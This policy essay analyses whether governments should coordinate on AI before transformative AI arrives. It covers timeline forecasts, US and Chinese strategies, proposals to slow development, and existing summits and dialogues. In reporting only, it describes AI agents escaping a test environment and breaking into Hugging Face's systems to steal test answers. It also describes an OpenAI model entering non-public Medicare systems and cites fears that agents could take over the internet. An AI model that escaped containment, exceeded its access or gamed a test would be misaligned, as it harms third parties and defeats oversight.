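Early rules can also do harm. Ord gives the example of American export controls on chips, which officials designed with shorter timelines in mind. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the controls may have helped China get ahead by giving it 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. A treaty could backfire in the same way, and would be harder to repeal than a national policy because every party would have to agree.

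Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, but accepts that one could backfire. It might provoke a backlash, or let companies stockpile chips just below the limit and then race when it lifts. Alternatively, it might become normal over time, so that investors stop betting that it will end and it gets easier to maintain. There isn't much evidence about which is more likely.

Limits on AI would also delay its benefits. If they delay a cure for a disease by five years, people whom the cure could have saved will die in those years. Slowing down may also increase some dangers. The Forethought note suggests that the period before superintelligence could carry an unusually high risk each year, for instance because AI makes engineered pandemics easier before it makes defences better. If that extra risk were 0.5% a year, ten more years would add about 5%. This counts against slowing down only if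 superintelligence would end the danger, which is far from certain.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a common pattern in which the benefits of a new technology are immediate, concrete and go to particular people, while the harms are delayed and spread across everyone. Governments are therefore likely to hear more about lost benefits than about risks, which is a reason to be a little suspicious when the costs of regulation seem to dominate a debate.

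The objection that coordination delays AI's benefits applies mostly to limits on development. Training inspectors, studying how to verify a treaty or setting up a hotline doesn't delay any cure. A government could fully accept the objection and still start on these today.

### Waiting for political incentives to shift

Leicht's objection is more practical. An early agreement might be a good idea, but states won't make a meaningful one. The United States has little to gain, because it can regulate its own companies without a treaty. Verification would require both great powers to expose secrets about models they increasingly treat as strategic assets. Middle powers know less about AI than the countries they would like to constrain, and have little leverage over them.

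This gets worse over time because governments' priorities change as they realize what AI can do, and they reopen earlier bargains. The European Union's AI Act began as technical legislation on a fairly marginal subject. When AI became politically important, heads of government took over from ministry advisers, distrusted the compromises they inherited, and nearly let the act fail. Leicht expects the same to happen with any treaty that takes years to negotiate.

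On this view, international agreements on AI will come as reactions to events. One of Leicht's examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. A costly naval arms race continued for years after the First World War, and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht thinks the 2015 deal that restricted Iran's nuclear programme may be the most useful model. Leicht wants experts to keep narrow, modular proposals "in the drawer" for a similar moment, because agreements drafted in a crisis can be terrible, as with the Treaty of Versailles.

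Events in 2026 partly support this. ChinaFile reports that Anthropic's Mythos model, which has powerful cybersecurity abilities, seems to have frightened American officials into opening a dialogue with China. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to talks between their governments. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that month that there would never be a good time for such diplomacy, but 2026 was much better than 2024.

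This is the sort of shift in incentives that Leicht predicted, but a new model caused it rather than a disaster. It also makes preventive and reactive agreements hard to tell apart. Leicht counts the Iran deal as reactive because the danger of nuclear weapons was already clear, although the deal was meant to stop Iran from building its first bomb. By that standard, a treaty signed after Mythos to prevent something worse would be reactive too.

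Political will isn't sufficient, either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government yet has institutions with both the ability to test models and authority over national security. Even if leaders had wanted a verified agreement in May, they could not have reached one quickly. Leicht and Ord therefore agree more than they first appear to. Both want people to prepare before the crisis, and they disagree mainly about whether it is worth seeking commitments from states before then.

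### Lead time and warning time

A simple example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a verification system takes five years to build and is useful only if it is ready when transformative AI arrives. The chance of transformative AI within five years is one in five, as Ord puts it. One group of governments starts building today, and another waits for the first clear warning. These are their chances of being ready in time:

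| Warning time | Start today | Start at the first clear warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80% | 0% (four years late) |
| 3 years | 80% | 0% (two years late) |
| 6 years | 80% | 80% |

The governments that start today are ready unless AI arrives within five years. Those that wait for a warning are always late if it comes one or three years ahead, but they do just as well as the early starters if it comes six years ahead. If AI is less than five years away, a six-year warning would already have appeared, so both groups would start today and be late. If AI is further away, both are ready.

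Waiting therefore never gives a better chance of being ready, if an early system works as well as a late one. It can still be the better choice when the warning is reliably longer than the time needed to build. In that case, governments that wait spend nothing until they have to, and can design the system for AI they have seen.

Of course, nobody knows how long the warning will be. Suppose that no clear warning has appeared yet, and that governments see three possibilities:

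- a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years
- a 30% chance that it arrives later, with less than five years' warning
- a 50% chance that it arrives later, with at least five years' warning

Starting today works in 80% of cases and waiting works in 50%. If being ready is worth 100 units, starting today gains an average of 30 units over waiting, so waiting is better only if it saves more than that. Collingridge's worry about ignorance could also reverse the result, because if an early system had a 50% chance of being useless for the AI that eventually arrives, starting today would work only 40% of the time.

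Starting early makes a difference only in the 30% of cases where AI arrives late but with little warning. These cases may be less common than they seem, because later arrival probably means a slower transition to superintelligence, and so more warning, according to the Forethought note. If AI arrives within five years, a five-year project will finish too late even if it starts today. Only something quicker, like the evacuation plan in Ord's volcano example, would help.

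People also disagree about how much warning to expect. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader found it plausible that AI would make half of all people unemployable years before it could take over the world, which would be an unmistakable warning. Another replied that such capable AI would also speed up the conceptual side of AI research more than a hundredfold, and that ten years of human thought plus a month of retraining would be enough to reach wildly superhuman systems. On those figures, the warning would last a little over two months.

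Governments can also do part of the work in advance. If they expect three years' warning, they could do the first two years of work now, pause, and finish when the warning comes. Their chance of being ready is still 80%, but they postpone spending on the last three years of work until they know they need the system. In general, the number of years of work to do now is the lead time minus the warning time. This assumes that staff don't leave during the pause and that governments recognise the warning at once.

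Waiting to coordinate depends on having enough warning, and disagreement about timing uses up some of that warning time because governments may well not agree that a warning is real. A government that expects transformative AI in 2050 will probably interpret an ambiguous incident differently from one that expects it in 2029. If they took two years to agree that a six-year warning was real, they would have only four years left to set up coordination that takes five.

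### Forecasts inside the comparison

The comparison relies on probabilities about timing. The one-in-five chance is Ord's forecast, and he accepts in the interview that a five-year project might lose as much as 50% of its value because AI could come first. With that figure, starting today would work half the time, which would still beat waiting for a one- or three-year warning. The same is true for any chance of early arrival below 100%. Governments with different forecasts could therefore agree that waiting for a warning is a mistake, provided they all expect the warning to be shorter than the building time and think the system is worth its cost.

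They might still not agree to start today, because they could choose a later date without waiting for a warning. On Ord's forecast, a system begun in 2033 would be ready in 2038, his median year, and so would have a 50% chance of being in time. That is 30 percentage points lower than if it were begun now, or about four points for each of the seven years of delay. A government that was certain transformative AI would not arrive before 2050 would lose nothing by starting in 2040. To get it to start now, the others would have to persuade it that its forecast is too narrow, or offer it something it wants for other reasons.

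## How do national strategies differ, and why does that make agreement hard?

Governments rarely publish a forecast of when AGI will arrive, so negotiators have to infer one another's expectations from plans and spending. The United States and China matter most, because their companies build the most capable AI. Neither has an official date for AGI, and both want AI throughout their economies. They disagree about which of them should lead in AI, and in 2026 the heads of several American AI companies began to disagree with their own government about how fast to develop it.

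### The American plan

In July 2025 the White House published a plan called *Winning the Race* (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It mainly aims for America to have the most powerful AI systems in the world and to lead in using them. It relies mostly on deregulation. Federal agencies are to review rules that hold AI back, and may limit AI funding to states whose laws would make the money less effective. In the preamble, which Carvao (2025) quotes, President Trump described the country's competitors as racing to exploit AI.

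The plan gives no date for AGI, and it's hard to infer one from its proposals. It calls for intelligence on foreign frontier projects and more research into how AI systems work inside, both of which make sense if very powerful AI is close. But it identifies slow adoption by large organisations, rather than a shortage of good models, as the main obstacle to getting the most from AI. People who expected AGI in two years would probably worry less about slow adoption.

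The Biden administration was more concerned with frontier AI than the Trump administration is. According to Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, much of Biden's chip export policy rested on the belief that AI could soon start to improve itself rapidly, whereas Trump's plan puts more weight on adoption and exports. The timing assumption behind American policy changed with the president, so a treaty partner would have to consider that the next president might change it again.

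### The dispute over pacing

The White House grew more cautious about AI in 2026. Officials still opposed strict regulation in public, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that they privately thought a hands-off approach was untenable. Fearing cyberattacks, they improvised restrictions on new models from Anthropic and then from OpenAI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

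A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. They wanted the option to slow down, because a company that did so alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

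In September some of the same people called for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all expressed support the same day.

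In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because the Hugging Face breach suggested that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. A promise to pace AI need not contain a date, but his case for making that promise in 2026 depends heavily on the forecast that such agents could arrive soon.

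David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, the call was another bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Earlier in the same dispute, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that it depends on what the regulation consists of. People who sincerely believe that a lone slowdown would fail would also refuse the dare, so refusing it isn't good evidence of insincerity. Anthropic did commit to admitting the evaluators whatever its competitors did, which imposes some burden on it but doesn't slow it down much.

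The industry isn't united either. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, add that the companies in favour haven't agreed on what "paced" development means. It could be a rule about capabilities, compute, or how much of a company's resources go into new systems instead of running existing ones. Trump had shown no interest, and some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

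### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei accepts part of Sacks's objection. His reasoning is:

1. American companies are ahead of Chinese ones by a certain amount of time.
2. If they slow down by more than that, and China doesn't slow down, Chinese projects will pull ahead.
3. This would be a serious risk to national security.
4. So without China's agreement, the United States can slow down only by about as much as its lead.

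Suppose, for illustration, that American companies are eight months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue as before. China catches up after 16 months. In that time the Americans make eight months' worth of progress, so they gain eight months for safety work. Slowing by a different amount would gain them the same eight months. If the lead is *d* months and the Americans move at a fraction *s* of full speed, China catches up after *d* / (1 − *s*) months, and the time gained is always *d* months.

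This calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) alleges that Chinese companies keep up partly by extracting the abilities of American models on a large scale. If so, an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, and the lead would allow more time than the calculation suggests.

In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead over China at several months or more. It expected transformative AI by 2028 and wanted Washington to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls on chips. Amodei's September essay argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so a lead of that size would be roughly enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would be far too little. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown,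 so an international agreement is probably necessary. In Lifland's view, the best way to get one is for the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) doubts that the lead in months is what matters. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and as AI improves, compute can increasingly do the work of researchers. A country with that advantage could lose a few months and still move faster afterwards. This is a decent answer to Sacks for the next few years, but it is weaker over a longer period because it relies on China remaining short of chips. Parrack acknowledges that the argument could go wrong if export controls fail.

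### China's plans

Chinese policy treats AI mainly as a way to improve the rest of the economy. The AI+ programme promotes its use in science, industry, culture, public services and government. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030, calls for further progress on the programme. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one.

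American export controls have influenced the plan's details. Kendra Schaefer explains in the same collection that the plan aims to get more out of the chips China already has, partly through a national network that sends work to underused data centres. It also calls for self-reliance in chips and software.

Chorzempa finds the plan otherwise strikingly similar to the American one, since both governments want to accelerate AI, spread its use and support open-source models. Just Security made much the same comparison between the plans the two countries issued in July 2025. Both governments seem to assume they can manage the risks after gaining an advantage, and neither wants strong safety measures that its competitors might ignore.

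The Five-Year Plan also endorses what Angela Zhang, another DigiChina contributor, describes as "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology develop and then intervene quickly once concrete risks appear. This approach doesn't require a forecast, but officials must have enough warning to act. It has suited China's internet companies, whose harms built up in public view, but it would suit AGI only if the dangers became visible while officials could still control them.

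### Whether China's leaders are pursuing AGI

ChinaTalk found no clear sign that senior Chinese officials expected AGI soon, but that was in early 2025, and the evidence was mixed even then. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in the Communist Party's newspaper that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. Several local governments had announced AGI programmes, and the Bank of China had promised a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) to support AI over five years.

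In ChinaTalk's account, sceptics reply that the money and programmes mostly had other purposes. The bank's trillion yuan also covered robots, biomanufacturing and new materials. When the industry ministry invited bids for "AGI" projects, it asked for data centres with just 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. It also grouped AGI with the metaverse. Regulators made Baidu wait months for a licence to release its chatbot to the public, which suggests the government was not in a hurry.

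Events in 2026 have mostly supported the sceptics. Johanna Costigan points out in the DigiChina collection that the Five-Year Plan encourages only the "exploration" of pathways to general-purpose AI, for which it uses the same ambiguous Chinese term as the Politburo did in 2023. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, doesn't mention AGI. Costigan concludes that Beijing sees AGI as a longer-term goal. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* likewise argues that Chinese strategy prioritises long-term development.

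Some evidence points the other way. ChinaTalk had suggested that if China radically centralised resources and changed its tone, this could be a sign that it had joined a race to AGI. Paul Triolo notes that the new plan calls for national computing hubs and explores building "ultra-large" clusters. But these would also be useful for ordinary AI services, and the tone hasn't changed much. The plan also came out before the incidents that alarmed American companies that summer, so it doesn't reflect how Chinese leaders reacted to them.

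Sacks's argument would hold even if China had no interest in AGI, because a country that only wanted better factory software could still catch up with one that stopped. China's intentions matter more for what it would want from an agreement. A government that isn't trying to build AGI might agree not to build it in return for few concessions, provided it believed the limit wouldn't hold back the kinds of AI it does want.

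### Europe, Britain and countries that want access

The European Union has put more effort into regulating AI than into leading in frontier AI development. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article carried by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, European AI rules are among the strictest anywhere, and Europe often sacrifices speed for them. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on the most capable general-purpose models. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit and has concentrated on testing models through its AI Security Institute. Both approaches can start with existing systems, so they require less agreement about AGI than a limit on development would.

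India and many countries in the Global South care more about who can use frontier models and on what conditions. They have reason to want access whether AGI is three years away or 30. A treaty that only slowed the leading companies would offer these countries little, and they might see it as a way for rich countries to keep the technology for themselves.

### A five-year limit seen by two states

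In this example, a leading state expects AGI in three years and a following state expects it in 20. A proposed limit would stop all progress towards AGI for five years, after which development would resume where it left off. The table assumes that each government discounts future benefits by 5% a year, so AGI is worth less to it today the later it arrives.

| | Leader's view | Follower's view |
|---|---|---|
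| AGI without the limit | Year 3 | Year 20 |
| AGI with the limit | Year 8 | Year 25 |
| Present cost of the delay, as a share of AGI's value on arrival | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Could a cheat reach AGI before the limit ends? | Yes, from year 3 | No |

With a five-year delay, the leader loses 1.05<sup>−3</sup> − 1.05<sup>−8</sup>, or 18.7% of what AGI will be worth. The follower loses less than half as much from the same delay because it falls much further in the future, so the follower might seem easier to persuade.

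But discounting shrinks the benefit of making AGI safer by the same proportion, and it hardly shrinks the limit's ordinary drawbacks. If the limit also holds back better AI for factories, hospitals and armies, the follower loses out immediately. It would see a restriction on its economy now in return for some extra safety in two decades. It could also repeat Amodei's 2023 objection that today's systems are too primitive to teach researchers much about AGI.

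The two states would also want different inspections. The leader thinks a secret project could produce AGI before the limit expires, so only very intrusive verification would satisfy it. The follower doesn't think anyone could build AGI in five years, so it may suspect that the leader wants inspectors in its laboratories for some other reason, such as spying.

Different forecasts can also make a bargain possible. The follower thinks it is giving up little progress towards AGI, while the leader may value the time very highly, so the leader could compensate the follower for accepting. Finding suitable compensation is difficult. A leader that expects AGI in three years would be least willing to give a rival advanced chips, the obvious choice, so lower tariffs or access to markets might work better.

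The leader in this example resembles the heads of American AI companies more than the US government. Costigan reports that in January 2026 Amodei predicted something equivalent to AGI within 12 to 24 months. The US government has never adopted such a forecast, so its negotiators might not offer much in exchange for a slowdown.

### Relative position

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the slowdown as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. In a true prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer joint restraint to a race, so reliable verification might be enough to produce an agreement.

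Concern over relative position is harder to deal with, because a state may dislike even a limit that everyone obeys. Suppose the leader in the example is one year ahead. If the limit lets the follower catch up, the leader loses a one-year advantage in what it considers the most important technology in history. If the limit preserves the gap, the follower spends five years in second place. The follower might accept this on its own forecast, which leaves 20 years afterwards to catch up. But if it gives the leader's forecast even a modest chance of being right, it has to consider that AGI might arrive three years after the limit ends, with the gap still there.

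Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. Anthropic thinks talks on safety are most likely to be productive when the American lead is large. A large lead gives American negotiators more to bargain with, but it also makes an agreement harder for China to accept, because China would have to either live with a wider gap or insist on terms that let it catch up.

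### Export controls and distrust

Export controls on chips give the United States much of its advantage. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argues that the controls also help American companies slow down safely, because they protect the American lead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, but executives at leading Chinese AI companies have also complained about the shortage of chips.

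The controls also make a joint slowdown harder to propose. When Amodei called for a slowdown that included China, its foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute this partly to fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy. Chinese officials' suspicion is understandable, since Amodei's company had asked Washington four months earlier to cut China off from more chips.

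The suspicion extends to safety policies. Anthropic doesn't allow its models to be part of fully autonomous weapons or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes these rules as a protective layer around the company's close ties with the American military. Americans can point out that, by Anthropic's count, only three of the 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published the results of safety tests as of 2025.

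Verification could make up for some of this distrust, but Leicht and Singer say the science is at an early stage and it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. The outside evaluators Amodei proposes could check whether an American company was keeping its promises. They would reassure a foreign government only if it trusted them, and that government would have to allow similar access at home to reassure others.

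### What companies know and governments don't

An American negotiator can count the country's warheads but may not know what an AI company has built. OpenAI described one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. Hugging Face detected the break-in and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own tests. If a company can take days to notice what its AI system has done, its government will often learn even later.

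This weakens any agreement that relies on recognising a warning, because the companies see the evidence first and have reasons to hide it or exaggerate it. Disclosure could frighten customers and regulators, but a frightening claim might also attract investors or, as Sacks suspects, favourable regulation. Evaluators working inside the companies would help, provided they report to somebody with the authority to act.

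### What foreign policy experts expect

Foreign policy experts doubt that governments can overcome these obstacles. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report on a 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, about the world in 2035. More than 80% of respondents expected fragmented governance, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. Respondents considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules, and more than 70% named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change.

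These experts probably understand governments better than AI researchers do, but they disagree about how AI will develop. About 46% expected the ability to build frontier AI to remain with a few actors, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and private groups. If the second group is right, a deal between Washington and Beijing would leave out most developers by 2035. The survey's most likely route to binding rules therefore depends on how quickly frontier AI gets cheaper.

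Waiting for an accident also depends on warning time. The accident would have to be bad enough to change governments' minds and still leave them time to coordinate. Within two months, the Hugging Face breach, which did very little economic damage, had helped persuade the heads of several American companies to support a slowdown. But in mid-September, neither Trump nor the Chinese foreign ministry supported one.

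### The shared interest in avoiding disaster

Rivals can still cooperate to prevent outcomes that would be terrible for both. The GCSP article argues that governments with very different political systems now worry about the same four risks: AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. China, South Korea and the drafters of an American bill are converging on a similar compute threshold for deciding which models need closer attention. The article recommends starting with narrow, practical measures, as governments did with civil aviation and nuclear safety.

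The case for agreement is strongest on keeping weapons from terrorists. The US and China can both keep dangerous models away from terrorists without either country falling behind the other, so they can agree to do this whatever they think about AGI. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would establish a protocol for this purpose. Agreement on cyberattacks is harder because both governments may want to keep the same tools for their own use.

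Loss of control is the most debated of the four risks, as GCSP acknowledges. If safety tests were enough to prevent it, the two countries could share methods and both would benefit. If prevention requires slower development, they would again argue about who is ahead and how soon the danger will come. Civil aviation also offers little guidance, because its rules developed over decades and a government that expects AGI in three years doesn't think it has that long.

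Leicht and Singer think Beijing may change its policy as Chinese companies begin to see evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. Those models are at least several months behind American ones, so the evidence would probably arrive several months later too. Amodei feared in September that a disaster on the scale of the whole internet could be only 6 to 12 months away. If he was right, a Chinese government that waited for evidence from its own companies could lose most of that time before it was ready to negotiate.

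## What do existing international efforts assume about timing?

Since 2023, governments have set up many international efforts to discuss AI without having to agree on when AGI will arrive. It is harder to tell whether these efforts would still be useful no matter when AGI arrives. To judge this, we can ask whether each effort's text names or implies an arrival date, what event would change anyone's obligations, how often the parties revise it, and how long it took to set up.

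### The summits

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with the European Union. The signatories cited "the rapid and uncertain rate of change of AI" as a reason for urgency but made no forecast. Their assumption about speed carried little risk, because they promised little more than to study the dangers and meet again.

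Later summits took place in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Companies also made safety commitments in Seoul. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The gap between summits has grown from about six months to nine and then twelve, over a period when most forecasters underestimated AI's progress.

The summits' focus has also shifted. Bletchley hosted an "AI Safety Summit", Paris an "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit". The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi statement, but it consists mostly of voluntary initiatives.

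No event triggers any duty under these declarations. Each host sets a new agenda, so the participants in effect revise the whole effort at every meeting. This lets them respond to new developments, but it also lets a host drop whatever the previous one considered urgent.

### Shared science

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, gives no date for AGI and allows for slower, steady or much faster progress. The report came out of the Bletchley summit. The interim version took six months to produce, and the first full version took 14.

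The report's own schedule does assume something about the speed of AI progress. Suppose each edition takes two months to edit and a new one appears every year. A minister who reads the current edition just before the next one appears is reading evidence that is 14 months old. At the average pace of 2019 to 2025, the length of task that AI agents can complete will have quadrupled in that time. The interim updates shorten this delay.

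The United Nations has a similar body with a broader membership. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments called for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 and approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over American objections. Members serve for three years and produce an annual summary that is meant to inform policy without recommending any. The General Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI.

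The UN took about 17 months to go from deciding in principle to create the panel to appointing its members. That is fast for the UN, and far faster than the two decades of assessments that preceded the IPCC. But if a danger arose within a single year, the panel might not publish anything in time to warn governments. Neither the panel nor the Safety Report can oblige governments to act on its findings.

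### Testing institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models. Ten countries and the European Union agreed at the Seoul summit to link them, and their network held its first meeting in San Francisco six months later. The institutes have since tested the same models together to find out why different teams get different results. Their work depends little on when AGI arrives, because they test whatever models exist at the time. But it assumes that dangerous capabilities will show up in tests before they cause harm.

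The network has no power over companies or governments, and its purpose has become narrower. Werbach (2025) writes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the Trump administration has limited the work of the institutes to cybersecurity and alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science. China set up a counterpart institute in 2025 but does not belong to the network. Any country that relied on the network for warnings would therefore need another source of information about Chinese models.

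### Company reports and a binding convention

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima process. The recommended practices include identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life. The OECD opened a reporting system for the code in February 2025, and 20 organisations had filed reports by that April. Public reports on whether developers followed the code therefore took about 18 months to appear.

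The G7 calls its AI code of conduct a living document that it can revise as AI changes, and the OECD asks companies to update their reports every year. A company that discovers a danger between updates can report it immediately, but the code doesn't require it to.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the only one of these efforts that would bind states by treaty. The Council, which has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union, started preparatory work in 2019 and opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union all signed on the first day. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. At the end of 2025 it still wasn't in force.

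Parties must assess the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take measures in proportion to how severe and likely those risks are. They must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that they find incompatible with these values. The same duties would apply to a far more capable system in 2045 as to a hiring tool today. The parties are to meet regularly and can amend the text, and any party can leave with about three months' notice.

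The convention gets this flexibility by leaving most of its content to national governments. Each party judges for itself what counts as a serious risk. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is excluded altogether. These exemptions could leave out much of the AI that other governments fear most. The convention also gives people whose rights an AI system has violated a way to complain and seek a remedy. This suits harms that happen one at a time and that a court can put right, but it assumes there will still be time to seek a remedy after the harm.

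AI can also change a lot before a treaty is ready. ChatGPT didn't exist when the preparatory work for this convention began. At the same average pace, the length of task that agents can complete would grow almost 400-fold in five years. A list of dangerous capabilities written in 2019 would have been out of date by the time the convention opened for signature, so the drafters were probably right to keep it general.

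### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly headquartered in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. The organization would focus on sharing technology and aligning national rules so that poorer countries don't fall behind. A country that wants better access to AI can support this regardless of whether or when it expects AGI.

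Interest in closer ties with China seems real. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at its World AI Conference in July 2026. But a country that joins an organisation to gain access to technology may resist if the organisation later asks it to restrain development. The original proposal did not commit members to stop or slow anything.

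### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

All these efforts either leave out one of the two leading AI powers or require very little of them. The talks between the United States and China are narrower but potentially more important.

Official US–China talks on AI had a short history before 2026. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) mentions one round of official talks and an agreement to limit the use of AI in controlling nuclear weapons. The two governments apparently had different ideas of what the talks were for. Geopolitechs reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. The Chinese side treated them more like past talks on climate change, as one way to stabilise the overall relationship.

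Donald Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit to restart talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). This time, trade negotiators led them. Fudan University researchers thought this was practical because the trade teams already met often, but they expected it to steer the talks towards export controls. Chen's *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. According to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the two teams held these talks during trade consultations the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September.

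The first conversation took place four months after the agreement to talk, even though both presidents wanted one and the negotiators already knew each other. That is quick for diplomacy. But in September Dario Amodei feared that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and four months is between a third and two-thirds of that time.

### Two versions of the September agreement

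Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the presidents had ended the visit without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet with two AI items, a dialogue and a channel for incidents. China published its own list the next day.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions in full, and they are nearly the same. Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But in the American version the two countries "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese version they agree to establish it. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and China promised it "in" November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh of eight items.

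The difference in name is more awkward. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the technology "super intelligence" or SI. According to the White House, Xi agreed to do the same, but the Chinese text refers only to AI. A chatbot from 2023 is super intelligence in the new American usage, but most researchers still use the term in its older sense, for something nobody has built yet. If a later agreement restricted "super intelligence" without defining it, one reader could think that it applied immediately and another that it might not apply for decades.

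Neither government has published much about how the channel will work. The fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it's unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a way to give rapid warning of serious incidents (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). A week later, another EconoTimes article, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026), found no public information on who would staff it or what a government should do after receiving an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

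An incident from June 2026 shows why the missing definitions matter. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's records had been accessed. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but it isn't clear that this one would have qualified. Even if it had, the alert would have gone to Beijing and not to Australia, which isn't part of the arrangement.

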